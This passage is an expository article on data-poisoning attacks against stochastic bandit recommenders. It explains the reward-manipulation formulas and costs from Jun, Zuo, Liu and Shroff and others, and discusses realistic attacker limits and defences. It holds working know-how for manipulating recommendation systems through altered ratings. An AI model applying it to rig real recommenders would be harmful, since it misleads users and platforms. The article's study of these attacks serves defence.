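# Attacks on stochastic bandits by adversaries with bounded and limited power

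## What is a stochastic bandit, and how do the standard algorithms choose?

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses from the same set of options and learns about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them suspects that some pay better than others, but can find out only by playing them. The problem goes back to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the options were treatments and each patient received one. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements, headlines and search results, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) also lists recommendations of films, restaurants and hotels among the applications. In many of these systems the feedback comes from the public, and anyone who can falsify some of it can influence what the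 algorithm chooses next. A growing literature covers these attacks and defences against them.

### The model

A restaurant recommender can serve as an example, as it does in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025). Each time a user opens the app, the algorithm recommends one restaurant. The user eats there and leaves between one and five stars, which the app rescales so that one star counts as 0 and five stars as 1. The algorithm is the *learner*, the restaurants are its *arms*, numbered 1 to $K$, and a recommendation is a *pull*. The rating is the *reward*. The *horizon* $T$ is the total number of rounds, all of which are genuine pulls unless someone plants fake records.

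In a *stochastic* bandit, each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull draws a new reward from it, independently of the past. The average of that distribution is the arm's *true mean* $\mu_i$. The learner never sees $\mu_i$ and has only the *empirical mean* $\hat\mu_i(t)$, the average of the rewards recorded for arm $i$ after $t$ rounds, and the number of those rewards, $N_i(t)$. It also learns nothing about the restaurants it did not recommend, so it has to explore. A learner that always recommended restaurant 1 would never find out that restaurant 2 was better. But exploring lowers the expected reward whenever the learner recommends a worse restaurant.

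*Regret* measures that cost. If $\mu^*$ is the highest true mean and $a_t$ is the arm the learner pulls in round $t$, then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i N_i(T), \qquad \Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i .$$

The quantity $\Delta_i$ is arm $i$'s *gap to the best arm*, and the right-hand form holds because each pull of arm $i$ adds exactly $\Delta_i$ to the regret. The definition uses true means instead of the ratings users gave. This removes observation noise and guarantees that regret is never negative (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

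Suppose three restaurants have true means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so their gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. A learner that has recommended the second restaurant 245 times and the third 74 times has a regret of 24.5 + 22.2 = 46.7, no matter how often it recommended the first.

A learner that recommended at random would lose 0.133 per round on average, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Good learners have *sublinear* regret, written $o(T)$, which means that regret divided by $T$ shrinks towards zero. Both $\sqrt{T}$ and $\log T$ (the natural logarithm throughout) are sublinear, but $\log T$ grows far more slowly. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 13.8.

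### How far off an average can be

Ratings vary even when the food is the same. The attack papers assume that this noise is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$, which means roughly that large deviations from the true mean are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any reward confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma$ equal to half the interval's width, so $\sigma = 0.5$ works for ratings between 0 and 1.

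For such rewards, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of $N$ of them misses the true mean by $\eta$ or more at $2\exp(-N\eta^2/2\sigma^2)$. That covers one arm at one moment. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, needed a guarantee for all arms at all times, so they split a total failure probability $\delta$ into shares of $6\delta/(\pi^2KN^2)$, one for each arm and each count $N$. The shares add up to $\delta$, since the sum of all $1/N^2$ is $\pi^2/6$. Setting Hoeffding's bound equal to the share and solving for $\eta$ gives the confidence radius that later attack papers share:

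$$\beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of every arm's genuine rewards stays within $\beta(N)$ of that arm's true mean throughout the run. For the three restaurants and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius $\beta(N)$ is 1.63 after one rating, 0.27 after 100 and 0.034 after 10,000. The first radius is wider than the whole rating scale, so the guarantee rules out no possible mean for an arm with a single rating.

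### Three learners

The learners that attack papers study most are UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. Each of them begins by pulling every arm once.

**UCB** stands for upper confidence bound. In round $t$ it pulls the arm with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i(t-1) + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i(t-1)}} .$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner pulls other arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) derives a family of such rules from the principle of "optimism in face of uncertainty", under which the learner treats each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. The family has a parameter $\alpha$, and setting $\alpha = 4.5$, as Jun and colleagues did, gives the factor $3\sigma$ for sub-Gaussian rewards.

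Here is a single UCB decision, in round 1,000 of the restaurant example, with averages that happen to sit exactly on the true means:

| Restaurant | Ratings so far | Empirical mean | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 0.800 | 0.151 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 245 | 0.700 | 0.252 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 74 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.958 |

The learner recommends restaurant 3 even though it has the lowest average. If the user leaves one star, the restaurant's average drops to 0.493, its count rises to 75, and its index in round 1,001 is 0.949, so the learner recommends restaurant 2 next. Five stars would have kept restaurant 3 in front, with an index of 0.962. The indices are nearly level because the learner always picks the arm with the highest index, and each pick reduces that arm's bonus.

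**Thompson sampling** uses randomness instead of UCB's bonus. In the version that Zeng and colleagues attack, the learner draws one number for each arm from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and variance $1/N_i$, then pulls the arm with the largest draw. With the counts in the table, restaurant 2's draw exceeds restaurant 1's about 9 percent of the time, and restaurant 3's does so about 0.7 percent of the time. Thompson's original rule was for yes-or-no outcomes. The Gaussian version in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) uses variance $1/(N_i+1)$, which hardly matters after the first few pulls.

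**ε-greedy** is the crudest of the standard algorithms. With probability $\epsilon_t$ it explores by pulling an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest empirical mean. The exploration probability usually decays as $\epsilon_t = \min\{1, cK/t\}$ for some constant $c$. Choosing $c$ is difficult because the known guarantee of logarithmic regret, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report, sets $c = 1/d^2$ for a number $d$ smaller than the smallest gap, and the designer doesn't know the gaps. In the example, taking $d$ just under 0.1 makes $c$ about 100, so the learner explores in each of the first 300 rounds and still explores with probability 0.3 in round 1,000.

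### Why a bad arm gets only about log T pulls

Once the best arm has been pulled many times, its UCB bonus is negligible and its index is close to $\mu^*$. The algorithm then pulls a worse arm $i$ only when that arm's bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N_i}$, is at least as large as its gap, $\Delta_i$. Solving for $N_i$ gives about $9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls. Over a million rounds, this is roughly 345 pulls for restaurant 3 and 3,100 for restaurant 2.

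Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a rigorous version. UCB can pull a worse arm only if the best arm's index is below its true mean, the worse arm's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or the worse arm has had few pulls. The probabilities of the two estimation errors fall so fast with $t$ that, summed over all rounds, they add only a constant number of pulls. The threshold for "few" is $36\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_i^2$, four times the rough estimate. For restaurant 2, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 8,100, so it is informative only after that.

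Under ε-greedy, each arm gets an exploratory pull in round $t$ with probability $c/t$, so over $T$ rounds it gets about $c\log T$ such pulls in expectation. For Thompson sampling, the chance that a worse arm's draw beats that of a well-tested best arm falls roughly like $\exp(-N_i\Delta_i^2/2)$, so after about $2\log T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls of the worse arm, the expected number of further pulls of it is small. The full proof is harder than this sketch and came only in 2012, when *Thompson Sampling* (2012) bounded the algorithm's regret by a multiple of $\log T$ with the best possible constant. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gave a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ that holds however small the gaps are.

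The simulations of Jun and colleagues show how lopsided the counts get. With two arms and nobody interfering, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds, and UCB pulled it 156 times in 10 million. (If the gap in the UCB run equalled $\sigma$, as it did in the ε-greedy run, the rough formula above gives 145.)

Jun and colleagues point out that this pattern follows from low regret alone. The term $\Delta_iN_i(T)$ can't exceed the total regret, so any learner whose expected regret is at most of order $\log T$ pulls each suboptimal arm at most of order $\log T$ times. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner which does well on every problem with yes-or-no rewards must also have regret of at least a constant times $\log T$, because with fewer pulls it couldn't tell a bad arm from the best one. Good learners therefore collect a great many observations of one arm and few of any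 other.

### Why the thin record is a weakness

All of this is efficient when the averages are honest. When an average is wrong, the learner has few occasions to discover it.

Suppose restaurant 1, the best one, averages 0.3 over 150 ratings, while restaurant 2 stays at its true average of 0.7. Restaurant 2's UCB index never falls below 0.7, so UCB won't choose restaurant 1 again until its bonus reaches 0.4. In general, UCB won't choose an arm with $N$ ratings and an average $d$ below the leader's until at least round $\exp(Nd^2/9\sigma^2)$, which here is round 42,900. With 300 ratings at the same average, it is round 1.8 billion, because doubling $N$ squares this bound.

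Thompson sampling would retry restaurant 1 about once in two million rounds. ε-greedy would retry it more often because its exploration ignores the averages, but it explores less over time, and the new ratings have to outweigh the old ones. Restaurant 1 would need 600 new ratings at its true mean of 0.8 to bring its average back up to 0.7. Even with $c$ as high as 100, exploration would take until the round number had grown about 400-fold to provide that many.

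Bad luck alone can cause a milder version of this. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB's regret is usually close to its logarithmic expectation, but the probability of regret of order $T$ falls only as a power of $T$. A few poor early rewards from the best arm can be enough to cause regret that large. This risk is essentially impossible to remove for learners that don't know the horizon in advance.

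### What counts as a successful attack

In attack papers, the attacker has a *target arm*, a suboptimal arm that the attacker wants the learner to pull in almost every round. By convention it is arm $K$. In the example, the attacker might be the owner of restaurant 3. The owner cares how far each competitor's mean reward lies above the target's. This difference is the arm's *gap to the target*, $g_i = \mu_i - \mu_K$. Here $g_1 = 0.3$ and $g_2 = 0.2$. The papers usually write $\Delta_i$ for both this gap and the one in regret bounds, so the two are easy to confuse. An arm worse than the target would have a negative $g_i$. Jun and colleagues count such gaps as zero, while Zeng and colleagues assume that the target is the worst arm, which is the hardest case for an attacker.

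A *successful attack* makes the learner pull the target arm in all but $o(T)$ rounds, at an *attack cost* of $o(T)$. How the cost is measured depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker alters genuine rewards, as in the earliest papers on these attacks, the cost is the total size of the changes. If the attacker adds invented records, it can be the number of records. Zeng and colleagues count each invented record as a round, so their $T$ includes both fake records and genuine pulls.

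The definition is demanding because it limits the attacker's total effort. An attacker who could make a sizeable change in every round could make any arm look best, which would tell us little about the learner. To succeed under the definition, an attacker must raise the number of pulls of a bad arm from about $\log T$ to nearly $T$, while the average effort per round shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. The learner's regret then grows like $\Delta_KT$, which for restaurant 3 means a loss of 0.3 in almost every round.

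In an attack on a stochastic bandit, the reward the learner observes can differ from the true reward it receives, and regret is measured using the true reward. In the *adversarial bandit* problem, by contrast, an opponent sets the rewards, but the learner receives exactly what it observes. Randomised algorithms such as Exp3 can still keep regret sublinear in that setting.

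## How did the first attacks work, and which of their assumptions are unrealistic?

Jun and colleagues published the first attacks that meet this definition in 2018. Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner and can change any reward on its way. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner pulls an arm $a_t$.
2. The environment draws a genuine reward $r_t^0$.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and chooses a number $\alpha_t$ to subtract.
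4. The learner receives $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$ and updates its averages as usual.

A negative $\alpha_t$ raises the reward, and zero leaves it unchanged. The attacker can choose an $\alpha_t$ of any size, and the attack cost is $\sum_t|\alpha_t|$. Every round is a genuine arm pull.

The protocol describes an attacker inside a large recommendation system. In such systems, one component often chooses the arm, another collects the reward and matches it to the choice, and a third updates the learner. Anyone who controls the matching step sees the arm and the reward before the learner does. The attacker also knows the noise level $\sigma$ and which algorithm the learner runs, but doesn't know the true means.

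### Why the attacker drags competitors down

If the attacker knows the true means, the attack is trivial. Jun and colleagues call it the *oracle attack* and use it as a baseline. Whenever the learner pulls a competitor $i$, the attacker subtracts $g_i + \epsilon$ from the reward, where $g_i$ is the competitor's gap to the target and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The attacker leaves a competitor alone if it is already more than $\epsilon$ worse than the target. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target looks best, so a good learner will come to prefer it.

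In the restaurant example, the owner of restaurant 3 might choose a margin of $\epsilon = 0.1$. The owner subtracts 0.4 from every rating of restaurant 1 and 0.3 from every rating of restaurant 2, so the learner sees both average about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for restaurant 3. By the rough formula for UCB, the learner pulls each of them about 3,100 times in a million rounds, and the changes to the ratings add up to about 2,200. With a wider margin of $\epsilon = 0.3$, each change is bigger, but the learner pulls each competitor only about 345 times, so the total change falls to about 380. For any fixed margin, a learner with regret of order $\log T$ pulls each competitor at most of order $\log T$ times, so the total change is also at most of order $\log T$.

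The owner could instead raise the target's ratings. Beating restaurant 1 by the same margin of 0.1 means adding 0.4 to each rating of restaurant 3. But a successful attack makes the learner pull restaurant 3 in nearly every round, so the changes add up to about 400,000 over a million rounds. Stopping early doesn't help, because genuine ratings would bring restaurant 3's average back towards 0.5. A competitor's false low average lasts much longer, since the learner stops collecting the ratings that would correct it.

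An attacker who doesn't know the gaps could guess an amount $A$ and subtract it from every competitor's reward. Jun and colleagues show that this works if $A$ exceeds the largest gap to the target and fails if $A$ is smaller, because some competitor then still looks better than the target. A large guess succeeds but subtracts more than necessary from every competitor with a small gap.

### Attacking without knowing the means

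The attacker sees every genuine reward, so it can estimate the gaps as it goes. Jun and colleagues first do this against ε-greedy. Each time the learner pulls a competitor, the attacker makes the smallest change that leaves the competitor's recorded average at or below

$$\hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)),$$

where $\beta$ is the confidence radius defined earlier. The factor of two is there because the target's average will move later. At the moment it may lie up to $\beta$ above the target's true mean, and in future it may lie up to $\beta$ below. Even if both happen, the target stays ahead, so the learner pulls it in every round in which it doesn't explore. The competitors get only their exploratory pulls, of which there are order $\log T$. The attack cost is then of order $\log T\sum_i g_i$, plus a smaller term of order $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ for the noise.

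UCB is harder to hold down because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. The attacker therefore needs an extra margin, which Jun and colleagues call $\Delta_0$. (It is a setting of the attack and has nothing to do with the gaps $\Delta_i$.) The attacker leaves the first $K$ rounds alone. After that, whenever the learner pulls a competitor $i$, the attacker computes a ceiling

$$L_t = \hat\mu_K(t-1) - 2\beta(N_K(t-1)) - \Delta_0$$

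and subtracts just enough to bring the competitor's average down to it:

$$\alpha_t = \max\{0,\; S_i(t-1) + r_t^0 - N_i(t)L_t\}.$$

Here $S_i(t-1)$ is the sum of the rewards already recorded for arm $i$, including any the attacker has altered. If the average would be below the ceiling without intervention, the attacker does nothing.

In this example, $\Delta_0 = \sigma = 0.5$, and the first ratings of restaurants 1, 2 and 3 are five, four and three stars, recorded as 1, 0.75 and 0.5. In round 4 all three have the same bonus, so UCB recommends restaurant 1, and the user leaves four stars. The target has one rating, so $\beta$ is 1.63 and the ceiling is $0.5 - 3.25 - 0.5 = -3.25$. For restaurant 1's two ratings to average $-3.25$, they must add up to $-6.50$. The genuine ratings add up to 1.75, so the owner subtracts 8.25 from the new one, and the learner records $-7.50$, which is minus 29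 stars on the original scale.

If the target's average stays at 0.5, UCB won't recommend restaurant 1 again before about round 270,000. By then the learner has so many ratings of the target that $\beta$ is close to zero, and the ceiling has risen to about 0.5 below the target's average. Restaurant 1 stays under the ceiling for its first few genuine ratings, so the owner doesn't have to alter them. But they also dilute the false rating, and UCB keeps recommending the restaurant until it has roughly 100 ratings, most of which the owner has to alter. The summed cost for restaurant 1 rises from about 8 to more than 80.

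In the long run, then, only $\Delta_0$ holds the competitors down, and it plays the part that the gap to the best arm plays when nobody interferes. UCB returns to a competitor only while its bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, exceeds $\Delta_0$. Jun and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB pulls each competitor at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times. The main term of the attack cost is this number multiplied by the sum of $g_i + \Delta_0$ over the competitors. With $\Delta_0 = \sigma$, the bound allows 126 pulls per competitor in a million rounds, and the cost is of order $\log T$.

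An attacker who knows the horizon $T$ can reduce the total change to the rewards to order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ by setting $\Delta_0$ in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The $\log T$ in the bound then cancels, so each competitor gets a constant number of pulls. The part of the total that depends on the gaps no longer grows with $T$. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could achieve this without knowing $T$.

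The simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards. Under ε-greedy, with a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the learner pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB pulled the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack. The total change the attacker made to UCB's rewards jumped near the beginning and then grew roughly in proportion to $\log t$. It was smaller for larger values of $\Delta_0$. These results confirm the theory under the conditions it assumes. They are weaker evidence about a website because, unlike a click, a normally distributed reward can take any value.

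### One large change per competitor

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, starts from a short calculation. Suppose the learner has pulled competitor $i$ a total of $n$ times, and the attacker wants UCB to leave it alone until round $T$. The attacker has to lower the competitor's average by its gap to the target plus its bonus at round $T$. Lowering an average of $n$ rewards by some amount costs $n$ times that amount, so the total is

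$$n\left(g_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}\right) = n g_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T}.$$

Both terms grow with $n$, so the attacker should act at the first opportunity, when $n = 1$, and make one change big enough to last the whole run.

In the restaurant example with a million rounds, the formula gives 5.9 for restaurant 1 and 5.8 for restaurant 2, about 11.7 in total, plus an allowance for error in the target's average. The oracle attack with a margin of 0.1 needed about 2,200. Extending the run to ten billion rounds raises the 11.7 only to 14.9, because $\sqrt{\log T}$ grows slowly.

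If the horizon is unknown, the attacker can't tell how large the one change must be. Zuo's solution is to widen the margin exponentially each time the learner comes back. In the expanded version that appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2024, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, the ceiling after a competitor's $N_i$-th pull is

$$\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - 3\sigma e^{N_i}.$$

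UCB's bonus takes until about round 1,600 to make up the margin set after one pull, and until about round $10^{47}$ to make up the one set after two. In general, UCB pulls each competitor only about $\tfrac12\log\log T$ times, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_i g_i$, ignoring factors of $\log\log T$. This settles the question Jun and colleagues left open.

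The same idea works against Thompson sampling, with $4e^{N_i}$ in place of $3\sigma e^{N_i}$ and a further constant to cover the randomness of the draws. The difference in the factor comes from the learners. UCB scales its bonus by $\sigma$, whereas this version of Thompson sampling draws with variance $1/N_i$ however noisy the rewards are. Zuo simulated both attacks for a million rounds with two arms, again with normally distributed rewards. With a gap of 1 between the arms, the average costs were:

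| Noise $\sigma$ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

Neither learner pulled the better arm more than twice in any trial. The gap between the arms' mean rewards had little effect on the cost of the new attacks. At $\sigma = 1$, raising the gap from 0.1 to 2 increased the cost of the older attack on UCB from 114 to 360, but increased the cost of Zuo's attack only from 14.5 to 16.8.

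### The least an attacker can spend

Zuo also proves that no attacker of this kind can do much better. The results are for two arms with normally distributed rewards and sufficiently long runs, and they hold even for an attacker who knows $T$. In them, $g$ is the better arm's gap to the target:

- Under UCB, an attacker who spends less than $g + 0.22\sigma\sqrt{\log T} - 1$ fails. With probability 0.9, the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/26$ times.
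- Under Thompson sampling, the threshold is $g + 0.1\sqrt{\log T}$. Below it, the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/10$ times with probability 0.81.
- Under ε-greedy with exploration probability $2c/t$, the threshold is $\tfrac16 cg\log T$. Below it, the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/4$ times with probability 0.8.

When UCB pulls the target arm for the last time, the better arm's index must be lower than the target's, even though the better arm has far fewer pulls and so a much larger bonus. Only the attacker's changes to the rewards can have offset the difference in bonuses, and those changes must total at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$, even if the better arm has only one recorded reward.

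An attack with too small a budget fails differently against Thompson sampling. If the average of the false rewards isn't low enough, the better arm still occasionally gets the highest sample, and in a long run the algorithm pulls it at least $T^{0.8}$ times before round $T/2$. The genuine rewards from those pulls outweigh the false ones.

For UCB and Thompson sampling, the lower bounds grow at the same rate as the cost of Zuo's attacks, up to factors of $\log\log T$, but their constants are loose. With a gap of 0.3 and $\sigma = 0.5$, as for restaurants 1 and 3, the threshold for UCB is negative until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{17}$, so it rules out no attacks at a realistic horizon.

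ε-greedy comes out as the most expensive of the three to attack as $T$ grows, which is odd for the crudest algorithm. It keeps pulling the better arm at random whatever the averages look like, and each of those pulls delivers a genuine reward that the attacker has to cancel. In the earlier paper, Zuo suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than algorithms that randomise. The result for Thompson sampling shows that randomness alone isn't enough. Thompson sampling's draws follow the averages, so an attacker who falsifies the averages also controls most of the exploration.

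The ranking can also reverse in a run of practical length. If ε-greedy chooses between two restaurants and explores with probability $1/t$, it pulls restaurant 1 only about seven times in a million rounds. An attacker who knew the gap of 0.3 could cancel it on those pulls by changing the rewards by a total of about 2, whereas attacking UCB takes a single change of 5.9.

### An attack on an unknown algorithm

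All these attacks except the oracle and constant ones are tailored to a particular algorithm, which an outsider may not know. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed this requirement. Their attacker keeps its own averages of the genuine rewards, $\hat\mu_i^0$, and subtracts an upper estimate of the gap whenever the learner pulls a competitor:

$$\alpha_t = \max\{0,\; \hat\mu_i^0(t) - \hat\mu_K^0(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_K(t))\}.$$

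With probability at least $1-\delta$, this estimate is never below the true gap, so each altered reward has an expected value no higher than the target's. The attack is effectively the oracle attack with estimates in place of the true means. It relies only on the learner having low regret, because such a learner will find the arm that looks best and stay with it. Liu and Shroff state that the attack succeeds against any learner with regret of order $\log T$, and that the total change it makes to the rewards is also of order $\log T$. They call this the first result showing that no good bandit algorithm is immune to such an attacker.

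The logarithmic cost needs a qualification because this attack, unlike the oracle attack, has no fixed margin, and its safety allowance shrinks as the estimates improve. A competitor with many pulls therefore looks almost as good as the target, and the learner needs many more pulls to tell them apart. A rough calculation for UCB suggests that the competitor's pulls grow like $T^{9/16}$, which is sublinear but much faster than $\log T$. Adding a fixed margin to the formula should repair this.

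In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the general attack changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack against ε-greedy, and by far more against UCB. It also made Thompson sampling, for which no attack had existed, pull the target arm almost all the time.

### What the attacks take for granted

No real restaurant owner could record a rating of minus 29 stars. An app might discard it as invalid or round it to one star, the nearest valid value. With rounding, restaurant 1 would average 0.5 over its two ratings, the same as the target, and the attack would fail. Smaller changes can also produce invalid ratings. The oracle attack subtracts 0.4 from each rating of restaurant 1, which turns one star into $-0.6$ stars and five stars into 3.4, neither of which a user can enter. Jun and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed unbounded changes and that bounded or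 discrete rewards would need a new analysis.

Zeng and colleagues first criticise the assumption that the attacker has access to every round. Nobody outside the company can overwrite the ratings that thousands of real customers submit. The attacks don't use most of this access, since the one that makes a single large change per competitor alters two ratings in a million rounds. But the attacker has to be ready in every round because the learner decides when to pull a competitor. The need for access also depends on the assumption that changes can be huge, because an attacker confined to the rating scale needs to make many more of them.

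The old model makes the attacker too weak in one respect. The attacker can change only the reward of the arm that the learner has just pulled, whereas someone with a fake account can review any restaurant at any time. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose an attacker who adds fake but valid records and can't change genuine ones.

The first attacks also assume that the attacker knows more than a real one usually would. A person who posts fake reviews may see the published ratings, but usually won't see where the app sends each user, and can't read a rating before the learner does. The attacks are also measured by the total size of their changes, which treats one change of 8.25 as equal to 825 changes of 0.01, although the large change would stand out in any log and the small ones might pass for noise.

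How realistic these assumptions are depends on the attacker. Almost all of them are unrealistic for an outsider. An employee or intruder who controls the component that matches rewards to choices could plausibly have access to every round and know which arm was pulled, but it's still implausible that the system never checks whether a rating is possible.

### Limits on a realistic attacker

Besides editing rewards or adding records, an attacker can change which arm is pulled, as in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020). The learner chooses one arm, the attacker secretly substitutes another, and the learner credits the reward to the arm it chose. An attacker that knows the true means can substitute the worst arm whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target. Each reward is then a real draw from an arm, so checking for invalid values would not detect the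 attack. However, the attacker can't choose the reward and can't make an arm look worse than the worst arm really is. If the target is itself the worst arm, the attacker can at best make the other arms look equally bad.

Research on defences often limits the attacker's total effort too. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses a budget $C$ to cap the summed difference between the genuine and altered rewards. The table below compares this and other possible limits with the assumptions of the first attacks. Its last column gives a channel in which each limit would arise.

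| Limit on | In the first attacks | More realistic version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each change | None | A fixed maximum | An intruder can take at most four stars off a review |
| Valid range | Any number counts | Only values that a user could enter | Reviews have one to five stars; an advertisement gets a click or doesn't |
| Total budget | Must grow more slowly than $T$ | A fixed cap $C$ on the summed changes | An intruder edits click records that an auditor compares with a second log |
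| Number of interventions | None | A limited number of false records | A fake reviewer has only so many accounts |
| Timing | Any round | Certain rounds, or batches with pauses between them | Fake reviews that arrive all at once attract attention |
| What the attacker sees | Every pull and every genuine reward | Published averages, or nothing | A reviewer sees a restaurant's score but not the recommendations |
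| Type of action | Edits the pulled arm's reward | Adds records, or redirects pulls | Fake reviews and click fraud add records; an intruder in an ad server swaps the advertisement |

Attackers face these limits in different combinations. A fake reviewer can use only valid values and a limited number of accounts, but can choose any restaurant and often when to post. Click fraud gives the attacker less freedom. A bot can lower a competing advertisement's click rate by loading the page and not clicking, which the learner records as a reward of 0. But the bot has to wait for the learner to show it that advertisement, because it can affect only the arm the learner has pulled unless it can also forge records in the log. It can't change what real visitors did, and each visit can take at most one click from the competitor.

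## What can an attacker do by altering feedback within fixed bounds?

A system can bound false feedback by capping the size of each change or by rejecting any reward that no user could have produced. The earliest attacks ignored both limits, which restrict an attacker in different ways.

### How large must each change be?

The constant attack of Jun and colleagues shows what a size cap does. It subtracts the same amount $A$ from every competitor's reward and works only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap to the target, which is 0.3 for the three restaurants. Here is what UCB does with three choices of $A$ over a million rounds, by the rough formula of $9\sigma^2\log T$ divided by the squared gap, with $\sigma = 0.5$:

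| $A$ | Restaurant 1 seems | Restaurant 2 seems | Target | Arm UCB settles on | Summed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Restaurant 1 | 247,000 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Target | 4,800 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Target | 320 |

With $A = 0.25$ the attack fails and requires the largest total change to the ratings, because the learner keeps choosing restaurant 1 and the attacker keeps lowering its ratings. With $A = 0.35$ the attack works, but restaurant 1 seems only 0.05 worse than the target, and UCB needs about 12,400 pulls to be confident of a difference that small.

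The threshold also limits more sophisticated attackers. If no rating can be changed by more than 0.25, restaurant 1's ratings will average at least about 0.55 in the long run, however the attacker times the changes. Raising the target's ratings doesn't help either, because the effect of a total change of $o(T)$ on the average of nearly $T$ ratings shrinks to zero. So a cap below the largest gap to the target should protect UCB from any attack of this kind with a budget of $o(T)$.

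A cap that tight is unusual, since most systems that accept one-star ratings would accept one in place of a five-star rating. More commonly, the altered rating must stay within the valid range, here 0 to 1. The attack in the table with the smallest total change violates this limit, because subtracting 0.6 from a two-star rating, recorded as 0.25, leaves $-0.35$.

### Why a floor on rewards raises the cost to order log T

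An attacker can lower a competitor's average reward to the lowest valid reward, $r_{\min}$, by replacing all of its rewards with $r_{\min}$, but can lower it no further, however many false ratings it adds.

But the competitor still has its UCB bonus, which shrinks only when the learner pulls the arm. For UCB to prefer the target to competitor $i$ at round $T$, even with the competitor's average on the floor, the counts must satisfy

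$$r_{\min} + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N_i}} \;\le\; \mu_K + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N_K}} .$$

The target has almost $T$ pulls by then, so its own bonus is close to zero. Dropping it and solving for $N_i$ gives

$$N_i \;\ge\; \frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{(\mu_K - r_{\min})^2} .$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a target mean of 0.5, $r_{\min} = 0$ and a million rounds, the right-hand side is 124.3, so UCB must pull each competitor about 125 times before it stops pulling that arm. (The target's own bonus is 0.006 at that point, and including it lowers the figure to 122.) *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument in a proof about records planted before a learner starts, but the argument doesn't depend on how the false rewards got there.

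In the previous section, the attack cost of holding down a competitor with $n$ pulls was $ng_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T}$. Without a floor, $n$ can be 1, and the cost is only of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. If the floor forces $n$ up to order $\log T$, both terms are of order $\log T$. Zuo's lower bound for UCB has the same form, with $0.5\sigma$ in place of $3\sigma$, so it also rises to order $\log T$ when the competitor has that many pulls.

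For restaurant 1, the two terms are 37 and 62, for a total of 99, compared with 5.9 for the single enormous change. Restaurant 2 adds 87, so the total for the whole attack is about 186 instead of 11.7. The difference grows slowly with the horizon, and at ten billion rounds the totals are 311 and 14.9.

### Overwriting competitors with the lowest value

A very simple attack reaches this minimum. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who intercepts rewards on their way to the learner and can replace each one only with another value between 0 and 1. The attacker replaces the reward with 0 whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

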